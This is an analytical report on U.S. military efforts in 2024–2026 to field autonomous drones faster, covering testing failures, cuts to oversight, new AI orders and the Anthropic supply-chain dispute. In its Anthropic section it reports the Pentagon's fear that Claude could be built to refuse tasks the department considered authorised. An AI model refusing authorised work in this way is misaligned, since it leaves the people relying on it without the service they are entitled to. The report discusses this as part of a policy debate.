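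| Ghost-X and C-100 | Reconnaissance drones | No, if unarmed |
| Dive-LD (reported) | Underwater vehicle | No, if unarmed |
| Uncrewed boats | Various | Depends on their weapons and how they select targets |

On this reading, the first systems may all have avoided senior review. The deadline could even have favoured human control, because a munition whose operator chooses the target needs fewer approvals. No official has publicly confirmed that the programme kept weapons semi-autonomous for this reason.

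The second group of purchases, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, focused on software that lets drones communicate and act together. One official told reporters that the aim was for systems to collaborate "to create lethal effects". An operator with two munitions can pick a target for each, but an operator with 50 may have to give the group an area and let the software assign the targets it finds. If the munitions then select their own targets, they become autonomous weapons and need a review that they didn't need before the software update.

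The people who would have conducted such a review were also promoting the programme. Admiral Christopher Grady, one of the three reviewers as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran its steering group with Hicks, who could waive the review. Horowitz advised her on whether the technology would be ready in time. Their early involvement could have led them to raise safety problems while they were easier to fix. But it is awkward to refuse a weapon after publicly promising to deliver it, and nobody outside the programme can tell whether these officials ever had to refuse one. There is no public evidence that Hicks granted a waiver.

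### Two drone-boat accidents

The best-documented test failures involved uncrewed boats. The Navy wanted them to operate in swarms without human command, whereas people steer most of Ukraine's naval drones by remote control. On 20 August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents.

In July, the Navy was testing boats from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters doesn't mention anyone being in danger.

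In an accident some weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. Each part may have worked in its maker's tests and failed only when connected to the other. The units involved in the Black Hawk shootdown had a similar problem.

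According to two sources, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon said its tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach", but didn't answer questions about the cause of the accidents or the paused contract. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

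The two accidents suggest that the software couldn't yet reliably keep a boat still when people expected it to stay put, which is a simpler task than choosing a target. Neither accident involved that choice, so they aren't evidence of whether such a boat would attack the wrong ship.

### Ordinary testing or too much haste?

The day after the report appeared, Kumar defended this kind of failure at the Brookings event. "They're blowing up some boats," she said. "But that's what testing is." She had left the government months earlier, so she was probably describing the general approach rather than these accidents.

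Her defence is a good one. The Mark 14 torpedo failed in war largely because the Navy, to save money, had not tested it properly in peacetime. Wrecking a few drone boats in tests off California may help the Navy avoid losing a battle with them later, and the paused contract suggests that somebody reacted to the failures. The apparent delay in deliveries also counts slightly against the idea that managers would do anything to meet the deadline, since they could have delivered more unfinished systems to reach the promised number.

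But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month while the tests were failing. That looks a lot like the concurrency that Hicks had ruled out. It would matter less if a software update could fix every boat, but a fault in the throttle or wiring could mean recalling them all. The towing accident is also hard to excuse as useful experimentation, because engineers can learn how a boat behaves under tow without putting a person next to it before they know its engine will stay off.

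A few facts would show which reading is closer to the truth.

| Question | What would suggest too much haste | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| How many test runs were there? | Two accidents in 20 runs, as opposed to 2,000 | Apparently no count |
| Did the programme finish the tests it had planned? | Managers cut tests to save time, as they did with the Osprey | Apparently nothing |
| Did later versions fail less often? | The same faults kept returning | No failure rates |
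| Did boats reach operational units with the faulty software? | They did, and nobody restricted their use | Production figures, but no software versions |
| Who could stop the work? | Only people responsible for the deadline | The paused contract, reported by anonymous sources |

In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general began a review that could at least help answer whether the chosen systems suit the Pacific, including its distances and weather. The review was still under way in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then the Pentagon had already ended Replicator under that name.

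For now, there is stronger evidence that the programme rushed its choice of systems than that it rushed testing them. Within months, officials selected some products that barely existed. There is no public evidence that they sent operational units a weapon that had failed a safety test.

However, testing and use overlapped. David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said at the same event that troops should get a "60% solution" quickly and find out what works. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander who called the programme's drones some of his most lethal weapons, and whose staff then spent about an hour listing things that needed fixing. Soldiers will quickly notice a frozen screen, but they probably won't notice if a munition mistakes one tractor in 50 for a tank.

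The two-year schedule left time for serious testing, but only if the testing began on the first day with finished software that was not changed afterward. Showing that a munition errs in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or roughly four a day for two years. An army could run that many with reusable test drones.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

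In autumn 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator's drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says the department dissolved Replicator. But in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said it was "very much alive" under a new name, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). His forces were practising with existing drones in secure places away from the western Pacific and simulating how the drones might help in a war.

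The new group belongs to Special Operations Command, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that Navy SEALs are heavily involved. Users who work this closely with the buyers can complain quickly when a drone doesn't work, as Lockwood's submariners eventually did. But the exercises are secret, to keep China from learning about the drones, and this also keeps out people who might notice a fault the users have missed.

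The group concentrates on larger drones, including one-way attack drones, which will probably be harder to keep under human control. Such a drone, flying at 180 kilometres per hour, would take five hours to reach a warship's position 900 kilometres away. In that time, a ship moving at 30 knots could travel about 280 kilometres. If jamming prevents the operator from sending a new position, the drone has to search for the ship, much as the old anti-ship Tomahawk did. Officials could still classify a drone as semi-autonomous if it aborted its attack when it lost contact, but in a war with China that might happen very often.

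The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon then asked for about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Most of the new money depends on a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Public accounts of the group's work in 2026 are mostly about this request and don't include a count of drones delivered, a test record or the name of any weapon sent for senior review. If Congress approved both this request and the proposed cut to the operational testing office, there would be far fewer independent testers to examine a much larger number of weapons.

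## American orders to field autonomy faster, 2025 to 2026

Hegseth cut the operational testing office by about half in May 2025. Over the next 18 months, he and President Donald Trump issued a series of orders to get drones and AI to the troops sooner. None of these orders repeals the directive on autonomous weapons. They mostly affect the people who test and approve weapons, who now have less time to do so.

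### The cut to the testing office, May 2025

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more than 40 years old. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it grew out of concerns that the services were testing badly and telling Congress too little.

When Hegseth signed his order, the Pentagon's testing office had 82 civilian and 12 military employees, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within seven days unless the office could justify keeping it. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected the order to save $300 million a year.

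GAO audited the results in the first half of 2026. It counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 under it and 45 by September 2025, though some of these must have been vacant, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees had stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, then fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or ended, but in some cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

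On these figures, the office's load rose from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post to 3.8. If we start from the 82 civilians who actually worked there, it rose only from 3.2 to 3.8. But the office limited the increase partly by dropping programmes, and neither calculation includes the contractors it lost.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They were short of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous weapons have to withstand. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space. When it stopped work on a support contract, its staff had trouble getting test data for about two months.

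The gap is widest for weapons that the services buy through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of other programmes. The directive's testing rules still apply to an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service buying it may be the only one checking that they are followed.

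GAO's staff interviews pointed to a risk of "undocumented" shortfalls, which a count of known faults would leave out. Suppose 20 of 100 new weapons have a serious fault, and a well-staffed office finds 15 of them while an understaffed one finds eight. Known faults drop by almost half, which looks like progress, but the number of faulty weapons fielded without a warning rises from five to 12.

Former officials disagreed about how much the cut would matter. Some said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that it might weaken the second opinions the office (DOT&E) provides without affecting safety, since the services run the tests themselves. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, thought the second opinion was essential. "You need to have DOT&E to tell you that you tested right," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut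 to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The Mark 14 torpedo supports his view, because Newport ran many tests but nobody outside Newport checked whether its depth recorder was right.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

In November 2025 Hegseth told an audience at the National War College that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the danger to troops who don't have the weapon they need. He assumed that accepting more of the first would reduce the second, which is often true, but if a faulty weapon reaches the troops, the acquisition risk becomes an operational one.

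Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI on 9 January 2026, in a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy doesn't define the word, which appears in a passage about adoption rates, so it might only mean agreement between offices. Either way, Hegseth decided in advance that the risks of delay were greater, a judgement reviewers would normally make for each system.

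The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, along with contracting and hiring. It tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

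The most important change may be a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive tests that Congress has written into law, but the directive on autonomous weapons is department policy. Going by its wording, the board's power might therefore extend to some of the directive's testing rules for a weapon that uses AI. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, and nobody has publicly reported that the board has waived its testing rules or the senior review it requires. The directive already lets the deputy secretary waive that review. Congress must be told of such a waiver, but might not have to be told of a waived testing rule.

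The under secretary for research and engineering sets up this board, and also has to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and oversees the work on minimum standards of risk. One person can do both jobs honestly, but a reviewer whose monthly task is to remove barriers may find it hard to reject a weapon, much as Grady and Hicks might have found it hard to refuse a Replicator drone.

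Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That goal is ambitious but sensible for an office assistant. If the same pace applied to software that selects targets, testers could hardly repeat their trials before each update. The strategy's measures of progress are speed of deployment, usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could include mistaken attacks, but none of the measures explicitly covers them.

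### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The April revision of the joint targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. It also suggests that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

Elsewhere the doctrine is more cautious. It tells the armed forces to avoid relying too much on AI output "without human oversight", and an appendix warns that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what their forces attack and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg could not tell whether the revision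 drew on the Iran war, and did not attribute the strike to AI.

The revision adds a warning but, as far as Bloomberg's account shows, no new check. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any. A warning alone would not have been enough for the Patriot crews of 2003, who had little training in recognising a wrong classification.

The doctrine also expects AI to raise the "tempo of operations", which makes oversight harder. Ten analysts who each work eight hours can spend 48 minutes on each of 100 proposed targets. If the software proposes 1,000, they have less than five minutes for each. They can keep spending 48 minutes on each target only if commanders add analysts or leave most of the list unused.

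AI could also provide some of the missing checks. The doctrine mentions comparing data from several platforms to confirm a target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. This might catch a school that an old intelligence file still lists as part of a base. The check is useful to the extent that its sources are independent of those used to identify the target.

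Outsiders can't study the doctrine for themselves, because the most recent version available to the public dates from 2018.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed a broader order on 5 June, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires them to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously.

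The memorandum's definitions are fairly demanding. A robust system maintains its performance even "outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading of controllability would rule out a munition that nobody can contact after launch, though officials could argue that correcting the software before the next launch is enough. The memorandum doesn't use the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment.

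It also orders some new safety work. Within 120 days, officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, a strategy for managing its risks and a plan for training staff to understand its limits. They also had to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. This work could help with a weakness of the directive, which requires "sufficient confidence" without setting out how to measure it. Whether it helps will depend largely on whether the testing methods include pass marks and who is left to apply them.

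The order most relevant to autonomous weapons required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No published update had been found by early December, though he may still have issued one. The defence committees should know, since he has to notify them of any change.

Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating but not replacing. The president's order would allow that, but it would also allow a much looser text, because it requires only that the update respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which covers both speed and reliability. A yearly review could let the department fix mistakes sooner, but it would also give officials who find a safeguard inconvenient a chance to remove it every year instead of every five or ten.

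### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

The September memorandum is easier to assess because it changes specific procedures. It covers systems that jam, capture or shoot down hostile drones. Many of these systems may be exempt from senior review under the directive, so the other checks matter more for them.

A Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer describes what happens when, for example, a base commander asks to use a small interceptor that another service has already tested.

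1. The officials who decide have to treat delay as an operational risk, and use the other service's approvals and test data where they are comparable.
2. They don't repeat the safety review if the system, its configuration and its use are the same, unless a "material change" creates a new risk.
3. Lawyers generally have ten days to finish their review once they have the information they need.
4. If testing suggests a low or manageable risk, the officials can grant a temporary or conditional approval.
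5. If they refuse, they must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's centre for counter-drone work.
6. If they do nothing for 30 days, the commander notifies the defense secretary's office.

Some of this is sensible. When four services each review the same interceptor for the same job, the last three reviews add little, and sharing test data could reveal faults that one service missed. The ten-day limit also allows some flexibility, because a lawyer who thinks the test data are inadequate can say that the ten days haven't begun, though someone might report that as a delay.

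The rule about reused reviews could cause trouble when a system moves to a new site. Suppose the Army approved the interceptor for a desert base with almost no air traffic, and the Air Force wants it for a base next to a busy civilian airport. The system and its job are the same, but a missed intercept or a wrong identification would be far more dangerous. A careful official would call the airport a material change, but a hurried one could decide it isn't because both cases are base defence. The announcement doesn't specify who decides.

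The announcement describes a written explanation for refusals but not for approvals, although existing procedures may already require one for approvals. The extra work should discourage lazy refusals. It may also discourage officials with well-founded doubts they can't yet prove, and faults often first appear as such doubts. In 1943, submarine captains were sure their torpedoes were exploding prematurely long before they could convince the Bureau of Ordnance.

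According to the announcement, the memorandum doesn't permit anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or the troops. Crews who receive an interceptor sooner must still follow the same rules about when they may fire it.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of his counter-drone guidance. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The correction removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to support drone programmes, along with a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with that lawyer's help. Components now send their finished legal reviews to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

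This could be a clerical change, since a footnote covers only the removal of references to the deputy. It is unclear from the footnote whether the fielding review still takes place, and Pentagon spokespeople didn't immediately explain. The legal reviews remain.

### One command for drones

In June 2026 Hegseth also created a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed weapons, who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The counter-drone task force is to "synchronize" its safety reviews with this manager. That is harmless if it only means agreeing on a timetable. But if the manager can influence the results, the person responsible for delivering a weapon also helps judge its safety, which the Navy's SUBSAFE programme avoids.

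On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team setting it up, called Project Agincourt.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team wants the command to start work by 1 October 2027. The team planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The reported milestones include job specialities for robotics but no date for a testing organisation or a safety standard. The memo is only a page long, so those may come later.

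The job specialities could be the plan's main contribution to safety. Patriot crews often moved on before they became proficient, and a soldier who spends a career with autonomous weapons has a better chance of learning when to distrust them. A joint command might also prevent confusion like that over Iraq in 1994, when the helicopters and fighters worked from different instructions.

But Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which probably include the power to buy weapons as well as use them. A commander who chose the drones himself may be slow to look for their faults, and his troops are unlikely to notice every time a drone selects the wrong target.

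A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Project Agincourt memorandum suggests that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Congress could therefore lose some of its bargaining power if it waits too long, though it would still control the funding.

Congress has other options. The draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would create a repository of failures and near misses. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider giving the testing office explicit authority over middle-tier programmes and restoring the senior rank of its deputy directors, who used to deal with the services at roughly the level of a two-star general. A separate Senate bill would cover incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. The repository and the incident-reporting bill would produce evidence about accidents, which the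 executive orders mostly don't.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse to let the military use its product in a weapon, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, did in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force.

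The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the dispute, given in a court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. In March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

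The Pentagon holds that the military should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. It also feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. That is a real safety concern, because a system that stops working in the middle of an operation can get people killed. The presidential memorandum of June extended the point to all companies, requiring that none be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on.

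Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Federal procurement law (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit | Federal district court in California |
| Ruling | For the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 | For Anthropic, in August 2026 |
| Main reason | The department could reasonably fear that Claude's restrictions would block authorised work | The government was punishing the company for its criticism |
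| Latest known position | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the government opposes it | The ruling was still in effect in late September |

The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

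On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

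Both rulings concern how far the government may go in excluding a supplier, so they don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Neither side seems to have published tests of Claude in a weapon. Amodei's judgment deserves some weight, since he had a financial reason to play down Claude's weaknesses. But he was judging a large general-purpose model, and his conclusion doesn't easily apply to the small object-recognition programs that run on drones like the V2U.

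It is also unclear how much the restriction on weapons would have blocked. If the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, as it told Bloomberg in June, Anthropic was refusing something the Pentagon wasn't doing. The Pentagon could answer that, as its targeting doctrine suggests, it may need such weapons in a future war, and that it can't negotiate with a supplier once the war has started.

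I think the Pentagon is right that a company shouldn't have the final say over how a democracy fights. Voters can't remove Amodei, and another company might sell the same service without conditions. But a supplier that publicly doubts its own product gives the reviewers information they would otherwise have to pay for. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic may keep their doubts to themselves.

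### What delay costs

The case for all these orders is that slow approval also kills people. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at an overseas base, and a new interceptor would save one of the two each month. It has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with five people aboard. Six months of testing would find any such fault. Six more soldiers would die during the wait, while the testing would save half a life on average (10 per cent of five), so the commander should use the interceptor now.

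The counter-drone memorandum, whose full title refers to "American Airspace Sovereignty", followed a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. At a base in the United States where drones have only taken photographs, no lives are lost during the same six months of testing, and the testing is worth doing. Civilian aircraft are also far more common there than over a battlefield. But Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields showed that small drones can destroy bombers far from any front, so a base that has lost nobody may still be in danger.

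Hegseth is therefore right that officials should consider the harm delay can do. Before 2026 some of them probably considered only the harm from a mistake, for which they might be blamed. But that doesn't justify deciding beforehand that delay does more harm, as the January strategy does. In the example, the answer depends on the number of attacks and the harm a fault could do. If the fault could bring down an airliner with 100 people aboard, a 10 per cent chance of it would mean ten deaths on average, and the commander should wait. An official can't work out the chance of a fault without tests.

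Supporters of the orders can also point out that both the targeting doctrine and the presidential memorandum require commanders to remain accountable. But a brigade commander who receives 500 drones can't test them thoroughly himself. If the testing office never examined them, he must rely on the manufacturer's claims and the service's own report.

Critics worry most about the loss of independent checks. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 staff cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that troops could receive untested systems. Warren predicted that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths. Both spoke within weeks of the cuts, and neither could point to a death that had resulted.

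### Evidence of harm, and how to find it

The audit showed that the testing office had fewer people and watched fewer programmes, which is evidence about the quality of oversight. More than a year after the cuts, it had not identified a faulty weapon that reached the troops because of them. Any effect on accidents might take years to appear, since many of the weapons the office stopped watching are probably still in development.

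There is even less evidence about the later orders. Nobody has publicly linked the AI strategy, the targeting doctrine or the presidential memorandum to a particular wrong attack, or to one that they prevented. The counter-drone memorandum was barely two months old at the start of December.

Some of the information that could reveal an effect is no longer on the testing office's website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported on 31 August that the office had removed all its public reports from the site. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. Congress may still receive its own copies, but the office missed a 60-day deadline to give it a separate report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and had not delivered that report by May 2026.

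The counter-drone task force, by contrast, will soon have a written record of every refusal and the reasons for it. If it also recorded every accident involving an approved system, the two records could show whether the people who refused tended to be right. According to the published account, the memorandum requires only the record of refusals, so for now the Pentagon will document the harm done by caution but not by haste.
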